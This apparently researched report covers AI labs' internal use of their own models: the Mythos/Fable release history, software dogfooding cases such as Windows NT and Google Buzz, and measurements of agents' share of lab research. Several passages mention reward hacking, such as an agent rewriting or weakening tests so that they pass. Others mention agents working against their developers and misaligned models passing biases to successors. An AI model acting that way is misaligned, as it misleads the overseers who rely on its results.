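# AI labs as the first users of their own models

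## What does it mean for an AI lab to be its own first customer?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They sell access to their models and also use them in their own work. Their engineers write code with the newest model and their researchers run experiments with it, usually well before anyone outside the company can try it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. OpenAI could use GPT-4 six months before the public could, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety group Apollo Research.

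Policy writers call this "internal deployment"; a plainer term is internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish it from development, with internal use starting once the model does real work and the company gets some value from it.

An AI lab acts as its own first customer when it tries a new model on real work, finds out where it fails and decides whether to keep using it. The word "customer" is used loosely here, since nobody signs a contract or pays an invoice. Software companies have long tested their own products this way, a practice called dogfooding. The lab is an odd customer because it is judging a product it built, and its reward is faster research instead of money. The lab's role as first customer matters because many people in the industry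 expect paying customers to push labs towards AI that people can trust, and there may be no paying customers for the first weeks or months that a model is in use.

### From snapshot to release

Training a large model takes a long time, and engineers save copies, called snapshots, along the way. Two snapshots of the same model can differ a good deal in skill and behaviour. Labs also make special variants, such as a "helpful-only" version that lacks the safeguards that lead a model to refuse dangerous requests. Testers can use it to find out how much the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

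Anthropic has published enough dates to follow one model, Claude Mythos Preview, most of the way along this path. Many of them are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. A system card is the report a lab publishes on a model's abilities, tests and known faults. (Anthropic also writes risk reports, which cover all its models together and estimate the overall danger.)

During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. This worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. The reviewers wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff got access on February 24, 2026.

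A company might fear damage from its own product because models like this one work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a command line. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that goes wrong can delete files. The reviewers were looking for misalignment, in which a model acts on aims or habits that its developers and users did not intend. According to Stix and colleagues, this can happen because developers specify the goal badly, so that training rewards the wrong behaviour, or because the model meets situations so different from training that its good behaviour does not carry over. One familiar result of badly specified goals is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, an agent assigned to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests.

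Anthropic announced the model on April 7, exactly six weeks after staff got it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also puts the internal period at six weeks or more. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and instead gave a group of partners access only for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and says that more than 40 other organisations also had access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so its use during the six weeks was not entirely internal. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

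A week later, on June 9, Anthropic launched a successor to Mythos Preview in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the successor as the first model of this class that anyone could use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, both have the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for everyone, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and is for vetted partners.

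The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). This was a rare case of an outside authority restricting internal users as well as customers. Anthropic responded by blocking all access. Fable 5 came back on July 1, two weeks after the controls began (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The split between a public Fable and a restricted Mythos has lasted through version 5.2, the newest listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

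Fifteen weeks passed between the first wide internal use of a Mythos-class model and the first general release of one. The public received a different model from the one staff had started using in February, with an extra layer of filters.

### The market argument

The case for expecting the market to produce trustworthy AI is roughly that people pay for AI that does what they want. An accounting agent that invents figures loses its customers, and so does a coding agent that wipes a database. To keep customers, even a seller who cares only about sales has to find out why the model departs from what people meant and fix it, which is a large part of what alignment researchers try to do anyway. This pressure should also grow as models improve, since a customer who hands over a week of work needs to trust the agent far more than one who wants a paragraph rewritten.

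Anthropic's founders have said much the same about their own business. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were enterprises that wanted a model that would not do unpredictable things or make up facts. Three years later, Fortune (2026) reported that the company's emphasis on safety had reassured corporate buyers. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told WIRED, "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" according to Briefly's summary of the interview, *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. These are sellers praising their own product, so their claims prove little about what customers reward in practice. But Stix and colleagues, who want much tighter control of internal use, also accept that companies have good reasons to make a model safe and reliable before selling it widely, because doing so helps their reputation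 and makes the product more useful. They add that these incentives are weaker for models used only inside the company.

The market argument depends on an independent buyer, a price, a rival to switch to, and faults that the buyer can notice. When a lab uses its own model, there is no independent buyer, and there are only weak equivalents of a price and a rival. But the lab may be better than an outside buyer at noticing faults.

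A customer's judgement carries weight because the customer owes the seller nothing and can refuse to pay. Economists call this an "arm's length" deal. An engineer at an AI lab, however, works for the seller. The engineer may well complain more sharply than a customer would, but the lab decides what to do about the complaint and loses no revenue if it does nothing.

A paying customer has to decide whether a result is worth its price. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (chunks of text, often parts of words) read and $125 per million written, so a job in which an agent reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost a customer $75. An Anthropic engineer can run the same job without buying anything. The company still bears a cost, because chips that are busy with internal work cannot serve customers, but no outsider compares that cost with the result. Anthropic's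 outside partners were independent users, but they did not pay at first either, because the company promised up to $100 million in free usage, with payment to start afterwards.

A lab's researchers are also less free than other customers to switch to a rival's model, partly because labs choose to restrict such use. An unhappy customer of Anthropic can go to OpenAI or Google. A lab's researchers could in principle use a competitor's model too, but this is becoming harder for the work that matters most to them. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. With Fable 5, it began to enforce this through classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for work on frontier models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training). Depending on the product, Fable 5 then either blocks the request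 or passes it to a weaker model. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. As a result, a researcher at another lab who would prefer Fable 5 for this work cannot simply buy it. If every lab does the same, each lab's researchers will have to choose between their own model, an older one and doing the work by hand.

Lab staff should catch many errors that an ordinary customer would miss, because they are experts, use the model all day, and know what it was supposed to do. When a public model fails, users post about it, journalists and researchers look into it, and competitors take advantage of it. Kwon and Casper stress that internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders learn what the company chooses to tell them. They also point out that paying customers want a stable version because their own products depend on it, while a lab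 can keep changing an internal model without any fixed release. A fault reported on Monday may belong to a version that nobody is using by Friday. These frequent changes can help the lab repair faults, but they can also make it harder to keep a record of them.

The argument doesn't cover some harms, whether the user is a customer or an employee. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, observes that testing a product just before sale makes sense when the main risk is to the consumer, as with cars and toys. A powerful model can endanger people who never use it, for instance if someone steals it or an agent works against its developers, and this can happen before any sale. Buyers don't take those people into account when deciding whether to purchase. Delaney and Acharya agree that no company wants its models to reward hack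 or end up in a competitor's hands, but they doubt that companies will spend enough to prevent it. Strict security slows research, some of the work benefits the whole industry, so each firm would rather leave it to the others, and the pressure to act often arrives only after a breach. Their case is mostly about security, but alignment work can slow research too.

### Internal and outside use compared

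The comparison below follows Kwon and Casper and the Apollo Research primer.

| | Internal use | Outside use |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Employees, and increasingly other AI systems | Customers and the public, mostly strangers to the lab |
| Access | Possibly company code, computing clusters and training runs; some staff can change the model's standing instructions | A metered interface with limited permissions |
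| Safeguards | Often fewer, including helpful-only versions for research | Training to refuse harmful requests, content filters, usage rules |
| Who sees the failures | The lab, and others only if it reports them | Users, researchers, journalists, competitors, regulators |
| Payoff for the lab | Faster research and a better next model | Revenue and reputation |

These are tendencies, and the evidence for some of them is thin. Stix and colleagues said in 2025 that their account of weaker internal safeguards was speculative because the labs had published so little. Mythos Preview fits the table imperfectly because Anthropic did review it before wide internal use, though only for a day.

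"Internal use" varies in who has access to the model and how much it is trusted to do. The whole company may have access, or only a few teams, or only the leaders. Employees may ask the model questions, hand it parts of tasks, or let it run projects and make decisions on its own. The more autonomy a lab gives the model, the more permissions it needs, such as permission to start experiments, and the less its situation resembles that of a customer-facing chatbot.

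### Why the payoff matters

An AI lab that uses its own model can benefit from the model's help in developing the next one, as well as from the immediate work that other customers pay for. This changes which tools are worth having for the lab.

Suppose a lab expects its next model to bring in $12 billion a year. A tool that brings the launch forward by one month is then worth about $1 billion in extra sales, before counting any lead over competitors. The lab should use that tool even if it is slow, awkward and unfit for outside users, and nobody would buy it.

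Companies already have modest tools of this kind that are worth running without any outside customers. Delaney and Acharya report that Google's engineers have a coding assistant called Gemini for Google, which the company trained on its own data and uses only internally. Meta used a model called TestGen-LLM only within the company, on Instagram and Facebook.

Stix and colleagues expect the sums to become much larger. The scarcest labour at a frontier lab is its AI researchers, and a lab that could replace or multiply them with AI might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Income from selling access to the model could then look small compared with the value of using it internally, and selling access would let competitors buy the same help. This forecast is extreme, but the incentive could shift even if it only partly came true, because a lab only has to believe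 that a month of faster research is worth more than a month of sales.

A lab has its own reasons to want a model that works, since bad results waste researchers' time and expensive computing. But it judges the model by whether it helps with research, which is a narrower test than whether a stranger could rely on it. Internal use also affects later customers. Kwon and Casper describe it as upstream of public products, because the models used inside the lab influence what the next products are like and when they arrive. Delaney and Acharya warn that a misaligned model doing this work could pass subtle biases on to its successors. The first outside customers would then be buying a product that already contains those biases.

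## What has in-house use of software caught, and what has it missed?

Software companies had products without customers long before AI labs did. In 1988 Paul Maritz, a manager at Microsoft, was running LAN Manager, a program for connecting office computers. It had no customers, and Microsoft was struggling to compete with Novell. According to GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food*, Maritz told the team that if they had no users, they would have to become the users. He wrote in an email, quoted in Caplan-Bricker (2013), that they would have to "eat our own dogfood and test the product ourselves." Brian Valentine, an engineering leader, then set up an internal server named "dogfood", and the word spread through Microsoft and later the industry.

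The joke behind it is older. Maritz credits Jim Harris, a Microsoft sales chief who used to ask after presentations whether the dogs would eat the dog food. *Eating Your Own Dog Food* (Harrison, 2006), an article in IEEE Software, gives two other origins: television commercials in which the actor Lorne Greene fed Alpo dog food to his own dogs, and a story that the president of Kal Kan Pet Food ate a can of the product at each annual shareholders' meeting. The Kal Kan story is closer than Harris's question to what software companies went on to do, because the seller tries the product instead of the dogs.

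Microsoft (2011) describes how its Exchange team, which makes an email server, moves all its own mail onto a version built from recent code. The programmer Joel Spolsky explains how this differs from ordinary testing in Joel on Software's *What is the Work of Dogs in this Country?* (2001). His company thought its website-making program, CityDesk, was about three weeks from sale. The team had opened every menu and checked that each command worked, but had never tried to build a website with the program. When Spolsky tried to build a simple one at home, he found 45 problems within two hours. Many were only inconveniences, but a few made it impossible to carry on.

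Real use also helps a team rank its problems. Baron (2012), an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues that managers who use the product know from experience which faults have to be fixed before release and which can wait. Microsoft still works this way and now calls itself "Customer Zero". Microsoft says its internal technology division was the first team to use M365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office programs.

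### Windows NT

The best-known success is Windows NT, an operating system that Microsoft released in 1993. *Climbing the Peak* (Zachary, 1993), a Wall Street Journal report from inside the project, puts it at 4.3 million lines of code, about 200 developers and testers, and more than $150 million. Dave Cutler, who led the team, wanted a new build nearly every morning so that the programmers could run NT on their own computers while they were still writing it. On most projects at the time, engineers put the pieces together only occasionally. In March 1991 the lab that assembled the builds also started using NT to do so, according to *Programming Windows*, a history of the system.

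Crashes were the easiest faults to notice through in-house use. If a build didn't run, neither the people who had written it nor their boss could work. Cutler once wrecked part of an office wall after a new build failed on his own machine.

Developers had several reasons to fix such faults quickly. A programmer who broke the build held up dozens of colleagues, who knew who was responsible. A new build came out almost daily, so the cause was usually in the last day's changes. There could be hundreds of these, but checking them was far easier than searching months of work. Breaking the build was also embarrassing, and in Microsoft's *Its on the whiteboard* a developer recalls having to wear goat horns.

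Shame stopped working as the team grew. Daily use still made everyone notice the faults, but getting them fixed took a manager with authority over the whole team. The same developer says that the group, by then in the hundreds, often went days without a good build, and that giving each team its own hour to submit changes didn't help. In the end Cutler moved into the build lab, and anyone who broke the build had to explain the mistake to him in person.

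Dogfooding was only one of the ways Microsoft found NT's faults. Every night, testers ran the newest build on 200 computers under loads that would rarely occur in normal use, such as reading and writing files nonstop until morning. On a great night, four of the computers (2%) failed. Staff investigated each failure the next day.

Some of the most important complaints about NT came from outsiders. Potential customers who previewed it told Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, that it was too slow, needed too much memory and had not been shown to run existing Windows programs. In September 1992 Gates announced that NT would miss its planned year-end release. That December he reminded the team's leaders that nothing annoys customers more than a familiar program running slower than before.

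Compatibility took even longer. Nine programmers worked through 200 popular Windows programs, and by early May 1993 about 160 of them ran well on NT. But PageMaker, a desktop publishing program, would not print under certain circumstances. The NT team could easily have worked on NT all day without finding this out, since people who write operating systems have little reason to use desktop publishing software.

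In the last week of April 1993, Microsoft's team fixed 1,132 bugs and found 713 new ones serious enough to need fixing. Zachary doesn't break the bugs down by who found them, so the share found through the programmers' own use is unknown. The case is good evidence that dogfooding gets crashes fixed, but weaker evidence that it would have been enough, because Microsoft never relied on it alone.

### Google Buzz

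Google relied on staff alone to test Buzz, a social network it launched inside Gmail on February 9, 2010. In the launch announcement, *Google Buzz in Gmail*, Ho (2010) promised that there was "nothing to set up", because each user would automatically follow the people they emailed and chatted with most. Boulton (2010) reported in *Google Buzz Privacy Backlash Not Anticipated, Google Says* that within 24 hours, several users noticed that their Google profile pages showed these contacts. A news report, *Google tweaks social hub privacy* (2010), gave the example of a boss who could discover that an employee had been writing to a rival company with job openings.

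In *Millions of Buzz users, and improvements based on your feedback* (2010), published two days after launch, product manager Todd Jackson acknowledged the worry about contacts, and Google made the option to hide the lists easier to find. Two days later, in *A new Buzz start-up experience based on your feedback* (2010), he conceded that this was "clearly not enough" and apologised. Buzz would now suggest people to follow, and users would have to approve them.

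Jackson also told the BBC that Google staff had been using Buzz "for a while", but that Google had not offered it to its Trusted Testers, a group of employees' friends and relatives who normally try products before launch. Kobie, in *Google admits Buzz flaws, but says no one was hurt*, quotes his admission that feedback from 20,000 Google employees "isn't quite the same" as releasing it to Gmail users. Boulton reports the same history, and both accounts rely on the one BBC interview, but Jackson ran the product and had no obvious reason to make the testing sound worse than it was. Bradley Horowitz, the executive in charge, separately told Boulton that Google had not anticipated the outrage.

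A long trial among 20,000 employees had not prepared Google for the public's objections, which came within a day. Some employees may have objected and nobody acted, but Horowitz's surprise suggests that any warnings were faint. In PRIVACY Forum's *The Google Buzz Launch* (2010), the privacy campaigner Lauren Weinstein speculated that people inside Google, who shared a great deal with one another, might not have realised how carefully outsiders keep the parts of their lives separate. The trial probably also reproduced the danger poorly, because an employee whose contact list is visible to colleagues has much less to fear than someone whose list is visible to the world.

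Most of the people who had something to fear from Google Buzz were unlike Google's engineers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, said that Google received thousands of complaints about the exposure of users' contacts, who in some cases included ex-spouses, patients, students, employers and competitors. Some of these contacts, such as a patient on a doctor's list, may never have opened Buzz themselves.

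The FTC also charged Google with deceiving users. It alleged that some people who had declined Buzz by clicking "Nah, go to my inbox" were still included in certain parts of the network, and that the "Turn Off Buzz" option did not remove people completely. Dogfooding should catch a technical defect like an option that doesn't fully work, but employees trying out their company's new product have little reason to leave it, so they may hardly have used the option.

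In March 2011, Google agreed to a settlement with the FTC that required it to set up a comprehensive privacy programme, the first the FTC had required in a settlement, and to accept independent audits every two years for 20 years. The FTC approved the final version 4–0 after public comment. Google did not admit to breaking the law, and Eric Schmidt, its chief executive when Buzz launched, had insisted that nobody's personal information was disclosed and that the company had only explained Buzz badly. To settle a class action lawsuit, Google also set aside $8.5 million for groups that teach people about privacy, according to Privacy International's *FTC consent decree and Google's Buzz social media integration*.

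### Which faults insiders catch

In-house use worked so well at Microsoft and so badly at Google partly because employees quickly run into frequent crashes but may never see a fault that affects only people in situations unlike theirs. If a program crashes once in every 1,000 hours of use, 200 employees who each use it for eight hours a day will put in 1,600 hours and see the crash once or twice daily. But if a fault appears only for people who are hiding from an ex-spouse, and no employee is in that position, the staff can use the program for a million hours without finding it. Adding more employees of the same kind doesn't help much.

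Employees who use their company's software can miss problems because they tend to use it in the same way each time. *Sampling every flavor of dogfood in the store* (2005) describes how a Microsoft developer deliberately installed test versions of Windows 95 differently each time, for example by leaving out a standard program or choosing an unusual network connection. Early in the project, nearly every attempt ran into a strange problem. Colleagues who kept to their usual settings could have missed most of these. In 2008, Microsoft's chief information officer admitted that staff never went through the installation that customers did, because they had always upgraded from a test version.

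For in-house use to lead to a fix, the fault also has to bother someone with the authority to fix it. Spolsky once worked at Juno, an email company where about 175 employees used Microsoft Outlook at work instead of Juno's own program. Juno's president insisted on showing users pop-up advertisements at six points, then got all six at home and suggested that two might be enough. The other employees also thought the program was bad, but management would not let them fix it.

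Insiders can get around many problems that would defeat a novice. Spolsky spent a whole day copying one New York Times page into CityDesk by hand, downloading 35 pictures and correcting about 65 links, before realising that a programmer could write a routine to do it. The routine did the job in half a minute, but most customers could not have written it. Spolsky was at least annoyed enough to notice the problem. People who have used a workaround for months may stop thinking of it as one, or assume that somebody else has already reported the fault.

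Buytaert's *Excessive dogfooding and zealotism* quotes Harrison's argument that engineers who use only their own company's tools pass on the tools' flaws because they "might not even realize an alternative approach exists". Harrison adds that new recruits who have used other tools could point out the flaws, but their colleagues press them to agree that the company's way is best. Buytaert, a developer of the web publishing system Drupal, took the criticism seriously and suggested that Drupal's developers use something else for their next project.

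Software that suits insiders' work may also be wrong for other people's. eWeek's *Dog Food Doctrine Deserves Debate* argues that programming tools built around the needs of Microsoft's enormous teams might not be best for a small one, and asks whether buyers would feel reassured to learn that new Ferraris arrive at the showroom on trailers towed by Ferraris. Insiders and other users can also have different stakes. An interviewee in The Irish Times' *Dogfooding* supported having staff try their company's gig work, but doubted that they would understand the problems of someone who works 14-hour days and feeds a family on the pay.

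The evidence is mostly the recollections of people who were there, and none of these cases compares a team that used its own product with a similar team that did not. Moskowitz, who worked on a version of the Unix operating system that everyone in the group had to run, admitted having no proof that the rule improved quality. Moskowitz claimed a smaller benefit, which was that the group tended to believe users who reported faults, usually because they had already run into the same faults themselves. But a user with a problem that no insider has met may then have a harder time being believed.

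### Where AI differs from ordinary software

Ordinary software seldom acts on its own. When Windows NT crashed, the programmer using it saw the crash, and that visibility got the crashes fixed. An AI agent can take hundreds of steps while its user is doing something else, and the user may look only at the result. If the agent deleted a file or weakened a test along the way, the fault might go unnoticed because it need not interrupt anyone's work. Google Buzz was a small exception among older products because it made a choice on its users' behalf, as agents do constantly. It chose whom they would follow, and that automatic choice caused the trouble.

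Ordinary software also seldom helps to write its successor. NT did so in a limited sense, because Microsoft assembled each new version on computers running an earlier one. But people wrote the code, and if NT failed during assembly, the likely result was a build that didn't work. An AI model that writes training code or grades a new model's answers makes some of the decisions itself. A bad decision can make the next model worse without causing anything to stop running, and the staff may then use that model to look for faults.

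## How much AI research do the labs' own models now do?

Frontier labs now use their models for much of the work of building the next ones. OpenAI's agents run for more hours each day than its research staff work. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude models led about a quarter of its research and development in August 2026. People still set the priorities and supervise the work. It is harder to establish how much this has sped up AI progress. The best outside estimate, that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled, is very uncertain.

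OpenAI has described its own use of agents in two reports, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026). The table combines figures from the September report with figures from the November report as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
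|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at API prices | More than $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Agent running time, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per human workday (mid-August) | 5.7 per researcher per day (October) |
| Success without human help on tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Success on tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

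### Hours and dollars

The 3.1 workdays measure running time. eWeek calculates that they equal 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work, which is possible because one researcher can run several agents at once. The total includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. By October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

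Running time is a poor measure of output. An agent that makes no progress for five hours adds as much to the total as one that spends five hours fixing a serious fault, and a slow agent adds more than a fast one that does the same job. The human side of the comparison is also imprecise, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

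The dollar figures are what an outside customer would have paid for the same usage through OpenAI's API, which charges developers by usage. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so the figures don't show what the usage cost the company. At $2,400 a day, the median researcher would use about $576,000 worth of agent time in a year of 240 working days, but nobody at OpenAI had to decide that the results were worth that much. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day and calls it a compute bill, but OpenAI didn't pay that amount if it valued the usage at list prices, as it did for the median.

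Use has grown very quickly. Emberson estimates the trend for the research group Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, and the rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months fits that rate. In an earlier account of agents across the company, OpenAI reported that the median user in its research division produced 56 times as much text and code with Codex, its coding agent, in June 2026 as in November 2025. Use by its lawyers rose 13-fold. These multiples are large partly because use started low, and the median researcher was still using agents only modestly in January. OpenAI does not claim that the amount of research it did also grew 56-fold.

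### Which tasks the agents finish

To find out what researchers were using agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring experiments as they ran. High-level planning was still a minimal share, but this is a little misleading because a good research idea can fit in a paragraph, while the code to test it may run to thousands of lines.

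Some of the most convincing evidence in the September report is that researchers asked one another for help less often. Unlike running time, this is a change in what people did when they had a problem. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knew of no other staffed channel that had taken over the questions. Researchers were apparently getting good enough answers from agents that they no longer needed to wait for a colleague.

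The success rates are closer still to what a lab wants to know, but they are harder to measure. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI system to read records of AI agents' work, estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can make the reported rate quite inaccurate. If 35 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 30 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 35% to 65%.

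In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks. That count doesn't distinguish a small correction from a rescue from a hopeless approach. The November figure of 46% for shorter tasks avoids this problem because it covers only work that agents finished without intervention.

An average of 46% also conceals large differences between kinds of work. In the November results, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved inference code, the software that runs a trained model. Watching a training run mostly means noticing when something has gone wrong. Inference code has to give the right answers and also run fast on expensive chips, which probably makes it much harder to write. (A researcher may still find a 25% success rate useful if a failed attempt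 is cheap to throw away.)

The 46% figure covers only tasks of a certain length that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate to agents. It excludes the work they kept for themselves, so it isn't the share of OpenAI's research that agents do. Researchers' choices can also change the success rate even when the agents stay the same. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. A researcher who delegates equal numbers of each will see a success rate of 40%. If the researcher learns what agents are good at and makes four out of five delegated tasks easy ones, the rate rises to 52%. The rate can also fall if people who trust the agents more start giving them harder work. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so better models and better delegation could both have contributed to the increase.

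OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a minimum success rate. In October, agents still failed to complete about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours, so OpenAI's researchers cannot yet rely on an agent to finish several days of work. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

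### Who has the ideas

For the November report, OpenAI also interviewed ten researchers. According to The Rundown AI, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of low-quality output. The researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better at coming up with ideas.

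If that account is right, agents went from carrying out people's ideas with one model to contributing some of their own with the next. But the account rests on ten people's recollections of a sample of ideas, and it is hard to tell who had an idea after a researcher and an agent have exchanged drafts for a week. The interviews are better evidence that agents sometimes make useful suggestions than that they can direct a research programme, which the interviewees also thought they were weak at.

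### How well people judge their own speed

In a survey of 101 researchers at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. By that estimate, six people with agents would get at least as much done as ten without, or at least 1.7 times as much per person. The question was hypothetical, however.

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial by METR of 16 developers who had worked for years on the software projects involved. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards,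 they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

The slowdown is out of date, because the tools were from early 2025 and today's agents are far more capable. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant. They were experts working on familiar code, yet even just after finishing the work, they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Perhaps typing less felt faster, even when they spent the time saved on checking and correcting the AI's code.

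In February, METR (2026) reported a follow-up trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thought these results probably understated the benefit because developers were holding back some of the tasks for which they expected AI to help most. If AI can turn ten hours of tedious work into one, a developer has good reason not to enter the task in a trial that might require doing it by hand. METR was also probably missing some of the heaviest users of AI, and it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work unaided.

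As AI tools improve, it becomes harder to recruit people who will work without them for a trial. A lab running a proper trial on its own researchers would have the same problem, and would also lose some of their work during the trial. Surveys are much easier to run but have not been reliable enough to replace trials. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

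Survey questions about speed can mislead even when people answer them accurately. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked instead how much more value they were creating with AI. It gave the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Doing this by hand might have taken many times as long, but without AI the researcher might never have bothered, and a dashboard that wasn't worth building by hand may not be worth much now. Adding up the hours "saved" on such projects would exaggerate how much more research is getting done.

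### From faster tasks to faster research

Research acceleration, the increase in the pace of AI progress that comes from AI doing part of the research, is what matters for the next model. It is nearly always smaller than the speed-up on the tasks AI does best, because the remaining tasks take as long as before.

Suppose a project takes ten hours, and AI does six hours (60%) of the work three times as fast. Those six hours become two and the other four don't change, so the project takes six hours instead of ten, which is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.67, times as fast. In general, if work that took a share *p* of the original time is done *s* times as fast, the whole project is done 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

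Better agents run into diminishing returns under this formula. If AI did the six hours of work instantly, the project would still take four hours, and research would be only 2.5 times as fast. The unchanged work was 40% of the project at first and is two thirds of it after the threefold speed-up. At that point, halving the time spent on the unchanged work would save two hours. Making the AI's part instantaneous would save the same amount and is presumably much harder. OpenAI also expects such a bottleneck, and warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of usage.

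In 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Gemini models to write and improve programs, had made one important component of Gemini's training software 23% faster. This reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%, which is a worthwhile saving because training is so expensive, but much smaller than the 23% figure alone suggests. Both figures describe a single improvement, so they can't show how much of Google DeepMind's research its models do.

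The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which they may not. If code becomes easier to produce, researchers can write more of it and do less of something else, for instance by testing five ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. In an analysis METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa tried to work out what this implies for Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

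Kwa considered a standard economic model, Cobb-Douglas, in which coding and other work can partly replace each other. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding and now produce eight times as much code, this model implies that their total output has grown by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. In a stricter model, every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if code took no time to write, researchers could only double the time they spend on other work, so they would finish twice as many projects and need twice as much code. Code output could rise eightfold only if the extra code was longer, worse or wasted. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

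The argument is weakest at that condition. Agents can write very long programs, and people are less careful about what they ask for when asking takes little effort. One reader of Kwa's post replied that agents let their team test more product ideas, but that good ideas turned up about as often as before. Kwa also mentioned that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had.

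Research needs computing power as well as labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, even though the company had paused some of its training in July after a security incident. Researchers' greater use of Codex partly explains the record, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. A lab that doubles its chips can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from AI. An agent that proposes a hundred good experiments is also of limited use to a lab that only has the chips to run ten.

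### METR's assessment of Anthropic

One way around these problems is to measure how quickly the models improve instead of counting what researchers do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes this approach. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that most of what outsiders know about frontier models has come from the companies themselves, so it was unusual for Anthropic to let an outside group examine its internal data.

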